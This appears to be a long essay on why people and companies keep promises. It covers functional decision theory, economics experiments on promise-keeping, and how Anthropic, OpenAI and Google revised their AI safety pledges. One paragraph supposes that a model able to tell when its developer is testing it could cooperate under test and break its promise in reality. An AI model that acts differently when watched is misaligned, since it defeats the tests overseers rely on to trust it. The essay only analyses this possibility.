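At 99% accuracy and a price of $1,000, a payer can expect $989,010 and a refuser $10,000. Paying would still be the better policy if the driver were far less accurate, though the accuracy needed rises with the price.

| Payment for a rescue worth $1,000,000 | Accuracy above which paying is the better policy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $500,000 | 67% |
| $900,000 | 91% |
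| $990,000 | 99% |

This is Gauthier's condition for a promisor whose disposition others can judge, in the special case where they judge honest and dishonest promisors equally well. If the developer in the running example gains 4 by breaking its promise, promisees must be right more than 83% of the time. If a race raises the gain to 20, they must be right more than 95% of the time. FDT therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty Gauthier had with promises that the promisor would gain a lot by breaking.

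The formula also requires the driver to recognise payers and refusers equally well, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose 95% of travellers would refuse to pay, and a driver expects everyone to refuse. He is right 95% of the time, but nobody gains by being willing to pay, because he leaves honest travellers behind too. Similarly, a promisee who is right about most companies may still be unable to tell which ones will keep their word.

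### What FDT changes in Gauthier's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of FDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, thinks FDT closely resembles the theory in *Morals by Agreement*. But unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizer, a follower of FDT doesn't first have to acquire a disposition. She can reach town without having considered whether to pay, work out there what her decision procedure should output, and pay.

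FDT also removes the difficulty in the toxin puzzle, because it gives you a reason to drink the toxin when the time comes, provided the device can reliably predict whether you will.

FDT also does not imply that Parfit's drugged man acts rationally, because it assesses the conclusions of a decision procedure and he is hardly following one. But it does imply that a sober man should refuse to open the safe if robbers can predict refusals well enough and attack only people they expect to give in. Some readers will find this just as hard to accept.

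FDT can require someone to keep a promise that Gauthier's revised test would let them break. The developer in the earlier example wins a contract worth 10 by promising outside tests, then finds that they cost 12. If, when it signed, there was a 90% chance that the tests would cost 4 and a 10% chance that they would cost 12, it could expect to come out 5.2 ahead. If the customer would have signed only with a developer that it expected to run the tests at either cost, FDT implies that this developer should run them even at 12, whereas Gauthier's revised test would let it stop. A firm that has won a race and now regrets a promise to share its profits could be in a similar position, provided that its early supporters could foresee what it would do.

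### Judging the act or the policy

Critics object that by the time the traveller chooses whether to pay, she has already been rescued. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that a person who knows exactly what she will get from each option should take the one that gives her the most. The traveller knows that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000, so by this principle she should keep the money.

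MacAskill's main example is much more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right-hand box, and would have left it out if she had expected you to choose the left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are alone in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to your choice. Under FDT you should take the left-hand box and burn, because an agent whose decision procedure selects that box almost always finds no bomb and saves $100.

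Abram Demski, a defender of this family of theories, replied that we should judge the choice by the odds before the predictor acted. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a sensible bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing and lost. The comparison is imperfect because you can still take the other box, while a gambler can't withdraw a lost bet. Demski would answer that a policy of switching whenever you see a bomb leads the predictor to put one there.

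In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz makes the same objection using the example of a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. FDT implies that you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since once you are being blackmailed, you can no longer choose not to be. But he accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

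Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT do better, which they consider a neutral test. About 99 in 100 travellers who would pay reach town, compared with about one in 100 who would refuse. Schwarz replies that who does better depends on how we measure success. Among travellers who reach town, the refusers end up $1,000 richer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) likewise objects that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

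Schwarz also describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse over their whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, so under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT in his position would stay childless and be happier. A commenter argued that the story becomes contradictory if every generation reasons the same way. Schwarz replied that he never assumed the father's choice was certain to match the son's.

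MacAskill thinks that CDT can capture what is attractive about FDT if we use it to evaluate people as well as acts. The best kind of person to be might be one who pays drivers and keeps promises, although paying is still the wrong act once she is safe. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) starts from FDT and reaches a similar position, proposing that we commit now to doing whatever it would have been useful to commit to beforehand. The traveller then pays out of loyalty to her earlier self, even if paying is irrational. But this proposal gives up what was new in FDT, because it requires an earlier commitment and drops the claim that paying is rational.

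FDT supplies what Gauthier lacked, a principle that gives the traveller a reason to pay when the time comes. But a defender of the redundancy claim can reject that principle, so FDT does not refute the justificatory version of the claim, and neither did Gauthier's argument. For someone who already finds FDT convincing, reputation is not the only reason to keep a promise.

Schwarz has a simpler way to make honesty rational. People who care about those they deal with can cooperate while following CDT. A grateful traveller may prefer paying the driver to keeping $1,000, and then paying is rational even if the driver is a poor judge of character. MacIntosh similarly suggests that Laura might simply want to do her part.

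### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

To apply FDT, the traveller has to imagine her procedure giving an output that it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a mathematical function, so this is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that by this standard, if FDT recommended refusal, the driver would have both left the traveller behind and rescued her.

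Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but note that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. Demski argues that CDT will eventually need a similar account, because physics is mathematical. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) is also about the problem of impossible suppositions. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a leading philosophy journal in 2020, presents FDT as a solution to counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

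*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether people can keep CDT and still justify the policy that is best in advance by changing their beliefs about which participant in the situation they might be. For example, if the driver predicts the traveller's choice by running a detailed simulation of her, the traveller may be unsure whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated and cares about the real traveller, deciding to pay could cause the rescue in the ordinary sense. But few human drivers can run such a simulation.

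*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) avoids impossible suppositions by starting from CDT. An agent works out what CDT recommends, then looks for things that match her own decision process, such as a copy or simulation of her. She checks the match with ordinary evidence and weighs it by how likely it is to be real. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain from it. This makes FDT more usable, but its advice then depends on the quality of the match, and if she finds no match she can use, the theory "just is CDT".

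### Who can predict a company in the right way?

The driver predicts the choice the traveller will make in town. People who rely on an AI developer usually have to judge what it will do from its record, its finances, its legal structure and what its leaders say.

MacAskill argues that someone can predict a choice without modelling the reasoning behind it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, or only how the person chose in the past. On the most natural reading of FDT, such a prediction doesn't depend on the person's decision procedure, so FDT and CDT give the same advice.

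Suppose people helped a developer because it had kept its promises for ten years, and it then gained a decisive advantage. Refusing to share its winnings would not change the record they relied on, so FDT gives it no reason to share them. The developer had a reason to build that record while it still needed help, but this was an ordinary concern for reputation.

Predictions from incentives give a company no additional reason to pay under FDT, even though they involve some thought about how the company will reason. A promisee may work out that a winner will no longer need anyone and will therefore default. But she would reach the same conclusion about every company in that position, including one that would pay. Like the cynical driver, she gives honest companies no advantage over opportunists. If promisees use only records and incentives, FDT tells a company to pay only when protecting its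 reputation is already reason enough.

Demski agrees that FDT seems to treat too few predictions as depending on a person's choice, and hopes a better account of such dependence will fix this. He also thinks weak predictors may track a choice slightly. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they heard as children, those Scots share part of their reasoning. Similarly, someone who knows how a company hires and promotes people may know a little about how it would decide in future. But a slight connection isn't enough to support a costly promise, which requires promisees to recognise honest companies much more reliably.

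A shrewd person who knows the company's leaders well could do better. *Pragmatic FDT* considers a human predictor who is a good judge of character and finds that the prediction is connected to the other person's reasoning, but usually too weakly to change the advice. A company is harder to predict than one person because several people make its decisions and some of them will leave. An employee who judges today's directors correctly may learn little about the board that decides ten years later whether to pay.

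FDT may apply better to promises made by AI systems than to promises made by companies. Yudkowsky and Soares note that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains, and often easier to predict. A developer that makes a deal with a model can run copies of the model to see whether they keep the deal, but the model can't run a copy of the developer. However, *Pragmatic FDT* points out that an agent that can recognise a simulation does best by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in reality. A model that can tell when its developer is testing it could therefore follow FDT and still break its promise.

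People who take these theories seriously disagree about whether to use them in practice. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, wrote in an online discussion that FDT lends some force to a criticism he often hears, that someone worried about AI should not invest in it. He used the term loosely to mean choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position, and he mentioned that Wei Dai had declined to invest. Dai, whose work Yudkowsky and Soares cite as another forerunner of FDT, replied that he did not endorse using FDT for this decision. He was unsure how to apply such theories and relied mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics. He had declined mainly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans, contributing to the risk or acquiring a conflict of interest.

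Dai's best guess was that different people's decisions have very little of the connection FDT requires, and that FDT therefore gives humans much the same advice as CDT. He and Tallinn were discussing an investment, but the point applies equally to promises. If Dai is right, a promisee gains little by learning that a developer's leaders believe in FDT, because the leaders could follow it and still break a promise once they no longer needed anyone's trust.

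## Do people and companies keep promises when nothing enforces them?

A promisee needs to know whether anyone keeps a promise against their own interest when breaking it would go unpunished. Economists have tested this by letting strangers make promises to each other and then giving them a chance to earn real money by breaking them.

### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game once in anonymous pairs. Player A could stay out, which left both players with $5, or trust player B. If she trusted him, B could take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 unless it came up one. Being trustworthy therefore cost B $4. A learned only her own payoff, so if she got nothing, she couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

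In some sessions B could first write A a message. Across this version of the game and a second one, in which staying out paid $7 each, 34% of Bs chose to roll when nobody could write, and 57% did when they could. Of the 48 Bs who promised to roll, 79% kept their word. Among those who could have made that promise but didn't, only 33% chose to roll.

The experimenters could still see what each player did, which might have kept some players honest. But *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment using a double-blind procedure designed to remove this influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

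It is harder to tell whether promising made people trustworthy or whether trustworthy people were more willing to promise. In a similar game described in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, players who could send messages but not promises were on average no less trustworthy than the others. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) also found in *Broken Promises* that a bare, pre-written promise did much less good than a message in the player's own words.

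Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, tested promises without pairing participants with a partner. In their first study, online workers could take 5 cents, or take 15 cents and promise to give 5 back later. The researchers told them that nothing bad would happen if they kept it all. Of those who took the larger sum and typed out the promise, 95% repaid. When the researchers asked for the money without mentioning a promise, 74% repaid, and when they left repayment open, 33% did.

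Self-selection can't explain much of that gap, because 84% of the workers offered the written promise accepted it. Even if everyone who declined would have cheated, about four in five of the whole group would have kept their word. The sums were tiny, but *Promises on the go* reports a similar pattern with €4 at a German university cafeteria. Of the students who promised to return at least half the money, 63% did so, compared with 22% of a control group who only decided whether to give any back. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) describes experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the United States in which a voluntary promise to be honest reduced lying.

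Woike and Kanngiesser paid a new group to guess what share of workers had kept the written promise. The average guess was 58%, but 95% had kept it. This weakens Gauthier's argument, because promisees this cynical will turn away many honest partners.

### One's own word, or other people's hopes?

People might keep promises because they care about their word, or because they hate to disappoint someone who is counting on them. Charness and Dufwenberg favoured the second explanation, which they call guilt aversion. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers it that he will roll. A roll is worth $10 to her on average, so B believes she expects 10τ dollars. If he cheats, he feels guilt worth 10γτ dollars to him, where γ measures how sensitive he is. He rolls if

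14 − 10γτ < 10,

which means that γτ must be more than 0.4. A man with a γ of 0.5 will perform if he thinks A is more than 80% sure of him, and will cheat if he thinks she is less sure. On this theory a promise works by raising expectations, and a promisor whom nobody believes has little to feel guilty about. If the public already assumes that the winner of an AI race will keep everything, the winner's directors could default without disappointing anyone.

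Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange messages in pairs before chance decided which of them would choose whether to roll. He then gave half of the choosers a new partner. These choosers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partners didn't know about it, so they had the same reason to expect a roll as partners who had not been switched.

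In *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2020), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa repeated the test with 226 students in Rome, using the original game with its single message from B to A. The table shows how often people who had made a promise themselves then rolled.

| Partner at the time of the choice | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 74% |
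| A new partner who had received someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

In Jena, someone else's promise made almost no difference, so people seemed to care about keeping their own word. In Rome, people honoured a stranger's promise nearly as often as their own, as guilt aversion predicts. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that Vanberg's students had made an informal agreement, since they could promise each other the same thing, and that people may feel bound differently by agreements than by one-sided promises. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022) report in *Promises or Agreements?* that people were most inclined to keep a promise when the other side had promised in return. If the same is true of AI developers, the leaders of rival developers might feel more bound by a pact with each other to slow down than by a pledge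 to the public, which promises nothing in return.

In both cities, about a quarter of people broke a promise to the person they had made it to. More than half would also have rolled for a new partner who had received no promise. So when a promise is kept, the person who received it can't tell whether the promise mattered.

### Bigger prizes and better excuses

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied a stronger temptation than four dollars, on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two finalists secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The finalists could talk before choosing, and about half explicitly promised to split.

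Of 574 finalists, 53% chose to split the jackpot. Those who had promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so, other things being equal, and no other characteristic predicted a contestant's choice as reliably. The share who split was 73% for jackpots up to £500 but about 45% for larger ones, with little further decline above £1,500. These rates include people who had promised nothing, and Woike and Kanngiesser read the study as showing no effect of stakes on promise-keeping itself. In their own second study, they raised the promised sum from 10 cents to a dollar, and repayment among workers who had understood the task fell from 98% to 89%.

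Contestants on the show were not anonymous, so some may have split to avoid looking greedy to their neighbours. Splitting also cost a player nothing if the other player stole. The results therefore show that many people will break a promise in public for thousands of pounds, but not how many would keep one in private with the same money at stake.

The wording of a promise can give some warning that it will be broken. *Malleable Lies* (2019) analyses what contestants on a high-stakes game show said beforehand, and finds that those who spoke conditionally or only hinted at cooperation were less likely to cooperate. People who plan to defect seem to prefer statements that they can later interpret as true. Similarly, a developer that promises safeguards "where appropriate" could leave one out and still claim to have kept its promise, although it may be honestly admitting that it doesn't know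 what will be possible.

An excuse, like a vague promise, can make it easier to break one's word. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) describes an experiment with 254 students, who were paired and offered two options: £6 each, or £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner. Most pairs who could communicate promised each other to choose £6 each. To earn the right to choose, a student had to finish a counting task before a timer ran out. Otherwise, a computer picked an option at random. When everyone had ample time, the student was clearly responsible for a selfish result, and 24% broke their promise. When the timer might have stopped the task early, the partner couldn't tell whether the student or the computer was responsible, and 51% broke it.

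Concern about appearances therefore explains a good deal of promise-keeping, even between people who won't deal with each other again. But the other 49% kept their word when they could have blamed the computer. Only 19% chose the equal split in sessions with the same excuse but no chance to make promises. The students also didn't stall so that the timer would run out before they had to choose, as they might have if they had only wanted to avoid thinking badly of themselves.

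### Are these only habits?

Binmore would say that these people brought habits from the repeated dealings of ordinary life, and that an hour in a laboratory is too short to unlearn them. The students behaved better when their partner could see what they had done, even though the partner could not respond, which fits this explanation well.

It is less plausible that they misunderstood and thought they would lose something by breaking a promise. That mistake should have made people in the control groups more generous too, but most of them kept the money. Most workers who repaid after promising said that they had an obligation or had made a deal. Players in the online ten-round experiment also had four weeks to unlearn any such habit, and many did not.

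Even if Binmore is right that people learned to keep promises because of reputation, they may go on keeping them out of habit when their reputation is not at stake. Similarly, a man who learned to save money when he was poor may go on saving after he becomes rich. His past poverty explains the habit, but predicting what he will do with his next pay packet now requires knowing about the habit itself. Such a habit is a disposition in the sense that matters to a promisee. Hume expected something similar when he wrote that a moral sentiment later joins self-interest.

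On the strict explanatory version of the redundancy claim, people would stop keeping promises once a breach put no future dealings at risk. These results show that this is false for many people when keeping a promise means giving up little. A historical version, that people would never have acquired the disposition to keep promises without repeated dealings, could still be true. The results don't vindicate Gauthier, since a plain dislike of breaking one's word would be enough to produce them.

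The habit objection is stronger when we extend these results to AI developers. Habits work best in familiar situations and when people decide quickly. A board deciding whether to give up billions of dollars will take months and hire lawyers, and somebody will point out that a breach would go unpunished. A habit may also fade once nothing rewards it. A winning developer that owed the public a share of its profits for 30 years would have to keep paying long after honesty had stopped being useful to it, and no laboratory experiment shows how many people would do that.

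### Can a company have a disposition?

A company doesn't feel guilty, and the people who made its promises will eventually leave. It has a disposition to keep its word only if whoever is in charge tends to honour promises, including those made by predecessors. That condition is hard to meet. If each new group of leaders has a 90% chance of honouring an old promise that the previous group honoured, the chance that the company is still keeping it is 73% after three changes of leadership and below half after seven. For the chance to be 90% after three changes, each new group would need to be about 97% reliable.

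The partner-switching experiments come close to testing this, because a chooser with a new partner is in much the same position as a new chief executive who inherits someone else's promise. In Jena, inherited promises had almost no influence. In Rome, they influenced only people who had made a similar promise themselves, and these people performed 70% of the time. People who had made no promise performed only 31% of the time for partners who had received one.

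Companies also make it easier for people to excuse a broken promise. Committees, lawyers and forecasts all shape a decision, so no single person has to feel that she broke the promise. If students broke their word twice as often when they could blame a timer, executives may well break theirs more often when they can blame the market.

In one respect, honesty is easier for a company executive than it was for the students. The students gave up their own money, whereas an executive who keeps a company's promise mostly gives up other people's. But if shareholders object, they can elect directors who will dismiss her, or sell their shares to someone who will.

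### When the owners change

In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some takeovers make money by breaking the implicit contracts that firms depend on. These are understandings that both sides rely on but no court will enforce. For example, young workers may accept low pay because they expect the firm to treat them well when they are older. Shareholders benefit from these understandings, so they have reason to appoint managers who will honour them even when it becomes expensive. Once the workers have done their part, shareholders would gain if the firm broke its side of the agreement, but the managers refuse. A raider who never promised anything then buys the firm and replaces them.

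Suppose honouring such an understanding would cost a firm as much as 30 quarters of trust are worth, while breaking it would lose the firm 24 quarters of trust. Honest managers will honour it anyway. The firm is therefore worth 6 quarters of trust more to a buyer who would break it, and that buyer can pay shareholders a premium and still make a profit. In Kreps's account, a buyer protects a company's good name because the name is valuable, but this buyer profits by breaking the understanding and damaging the name.

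MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier also applies to companies. Once a company's disposition to be honest has served its purpose, shareholders can drop that disposition by accepting an offer for their shares.

Later studies suggest that such breaches happen but account for only a small part of the premium buyers pay. In 1990, Jeffrey Pontiff, Shleifer and Michael Weisbach studied how often buyers in American takeovers took surplus money from the acquired company's pension fund. Workers might have expected any money beyond the legal requirement to protect their pensions against inflation, but a new owner could close the plan and take it. Within two years of the takeover, about 15% of hostile acquirers had done so, compared with about 8% of friendly ones. When they did, the money came to roughly 11% of the takeover premium. In a study of union wage contracts the same year, Joshua Rosett also found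 that workers' losses explained little of the premium.

These figures don't show that most acquirers were honest. Many of the firms may have had no surplus worth taking, and a buyer can break an understanding in ways that pension and wage records don't show. It is also debatable whether taking a surplus breaks a promise anyone made. Still, Shleifer and Summers would predict the difference between hostile and friendly buyers, since a hostile buyer is more likely to replace the managers who gave the assurances.

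If takeovers threaten a company's promises, protection against takeovers should make those promises more credible. William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi tested this in 2015 on companies that were going public. Companies with important customers, suppliers or partners had adopted more takeover defences, and companies with more defences kept their business relationships longer. But companies that expected long relationships may have chosen stronger defences, so the defences may not have caused the difference. Takeover defences also protect managers whether they want to keep promises or break them.

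### Making a promise outlast the people who made it

A company can write a promise into its charter, where new directors will find it, and a trust with the right to appoint directors can choose people who care about keeping it. In 2023 Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This kind of arrangement makes it harder for a company to lose its disposition to keep a promise, though it still depends on the trustees being willing to use their power when the promise becomes expensive to keep.

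Hiring works more slowly. A company known for keeping its word attracts people who value that, and they may then hire others like themselves. Fast growth weakens the effect. If a company doubles its staff every year, three quarters of its employees will have joined within the past two years, even if nobody leaves, and many of them will know about an older promise only from reading it.

A modest remedy, suggested by the Rome experiment, is for incoming directors and executives to publicly repeat the company's important promises in their own names. People who had made a promise of their own were more than twice as likely to honour an inherited one as people who had not. Some of that gap probably exists because people who choose to make promises are already more inclined to keep them. Promisees could use that too, since a new director's refusal to repeat a promise would be a warning while they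 could still respond.

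## The tests applied to AI developers' promises, 2023 to 2026

A kept promise is evidence of a disposition to keep promises only if the promiser would have gained more by breaking it. The table extends this point to broken promises.

| | Keeping the promise paid better | Breaking the promise paid better |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer kept it** | Fits both explanations | Suggests a disposition to keep promises |
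| **Developer broke it** | Suggests a mistake, or a motive other than profit | Fits reputation, and counts against a strong disposition |

Suppose a promisee thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is disposed to keep its word. When keeping a promise would mean a clear loss, a developer with that disposition keeps it 90% of the time, and one without it does so 10% of the time, by misjudging its own interest. The promisee should raise her estimate to 79% if the developer keeps such a promise and lower it to about 5% if the developer breaks it.

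In practice, an observer can seldom tell whether keeping a promise was a loss for the developer, because that depends on what its managers expected at the time. Dropped promises can be easier to interpret. If the managers could see that dropping a promise would hurt the company's reputation and dropped it anyway, then neither reputation nor disposition was strong enough to make them keep it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

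Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

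The table follows that promise through the policy's later versions.

| Version | Date | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
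| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard for current models no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause, and promises delays only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic keeps the approach of version 3.0 and revises some thresholds and procedures |

The emergency Anthropic had in mind in 2023 was a reckless bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in version 2 covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would try to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, although it appeared only in a footnote. On the first page of the same document, Anthropic still described its 2023 policy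 as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only that summary would have thought the promise much firmer than the footnote made it.

In May 2025, Anthropic first activated ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, and made a small change that narrowed what the security part of ASL-3 had to withstand. The new text excluded a wider group of insiders than the old one, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not require protection against the wider group. That may be correct, but the company made this judgment about its own promise just when it had to keep it.

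Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by hostile states, into the second group. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

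An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in relation to its competitors. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, which means roughly models that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the wording of version 3.4:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
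- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen. It remains free to pause in any other situation and says it would strongly consider doing so.

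### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed the danger thresholds, so the company could not make a convincing public case that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

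Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it. He had helped METR design this kind of policy in 2023, and he maintained that a voluntary pause by a single company was never a main goal. He saw the original as a first draft and was frustrated that people treated it as sacred. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before it took effect.

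Zvi Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but came to think it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment on paper that it would not follow. They also report that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments. So the promisees never agreed on whether Anthropic had broken its word, and without agreement they could hardly act together to punish it.

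### Could people have seen it coming?

Anthropic potentially had an enormous amount to gain from dropping the promise. According to Karnofsky, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the security requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or taking some other step that would slow the company just as much.

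Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $8.4 billion a quarter, half of what it took in during the third quarter of 2026, and that $1 billion of its quarterly income depends on its reputation for keeping safety promises. With the running example's δ of 0.96, a pause of three quarters would cost about $24 billion, roughly what all its future trust is worth. If the pause were longer, the company would gain by dropping the promise even if nobody ever trusted it again. These figures are illustrative, and the actual penalty was far milder than a permanent loss of trust. App downloads and revenue show little sign that customers minded.

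Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. But it could have escaped the promise in a way that was much harder to detect. The company ran the tests that decided whether a model had passed a threshold, and the results were ambiguous, so it could have left the promise formally in place and kept concluding that its models fell short. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure in this direction, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

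Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy change log on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that passing the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. A pass would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the main risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. In the meantime, Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The policy rewrite had been under way for a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to one test.

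Anthropic gave up the promise openly, accepting criticism that it could have postponed. A developer that cared only about appearances might have preferred the ambiguous tests. The openness is modest evidence that Anthropic's managers care about being honest about their intentions, although giving up the promise is also evidence that they were not disposed to keep it. Self-interest could also explain the openness, since staff who knew the test results might have exposed any pretence.

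The horizon explains less, because Anthropic had no last round in sight in February 2026, and its staff, its customers and several governments could all still respond. However, the promise shared a weakness with the Windfall Clause: it brought Anthropic goodwill in 2023, but its demanding part would apply only once the company's models had become much more capable. Such promises are easiest to revise early, and Karnofsky argued that abandoning the policy at the last possible moment would send a worse signal to other developers.

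The race between developers matters most, and Anthropic gave it as a reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, some firms would gladly slow down together but do better by racing than by slowing down alone. Anthropic's appendix on competitors comes close to stating the resulting strategy, which is to slow down only if others do. Karnofsky's view is more pessimistic than the model, since he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, whatever Anthropic offered in return.

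However, no rival had yet done anything to trigger the exception in version 2. Anthropic accepts in version 3.0 that the situation it fears has not arisen. In Kavka's terms, Anthropic was not refusing to perform for somebody who had already broken an agreement. A promisee who had planned to treat a rival's reckless release as her warning would therefore not have received that warning.

Someone who applied these tests in late 2024 would have had good reason to expect the promise to weaken before it became hard to keep. The text already contained the exception, and METR's original proposal had recommended a similar one. Williams and Freund write that they had thought a pause unlikely even before the change. But hindsight makes such a forecast look easier than it was, and no one could have used the tests to predict when or how the promise would change.

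The change is strong evidence against a disposition to keep every promise regardless of the consequences, but weaker evidence against the disposition Gauthier recommended. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate, so she would never have made an unconditional promise to pause, and might well adopt something like the new appendix. We could tell whether Anthropic has that disposition only if one of the appendix's conditions were met when delay was expensive. Even then, the company would have to agree that the condition applied, and "clear evidence" about a rival's unreleased models will be hard to get.

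### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share.

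This promise failed two tests. Computing power was scarce, so OpenAI had something to gain every week by using it for products, and outsiders could not see how much the team received. Because the pledge included no schedule, OpenAI could have pointed out that more than three of the four years remained. The staff could see what was happening, but their strongest sanction was to leave, which made the team easier to close. The episode fits the reputation model well and gives no sign of a disposition strong enough to protect a promise that few people could check.

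Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included an exception like the one in Anthropic's version 2. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. A promisee can at least read this exception in advance, and she should value the promise as one to be about as careful as the least careful serious rival allows, with some limits.

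In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after thousands of its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It removed that pledge from its published principles more than six years later, in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified the new principles by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

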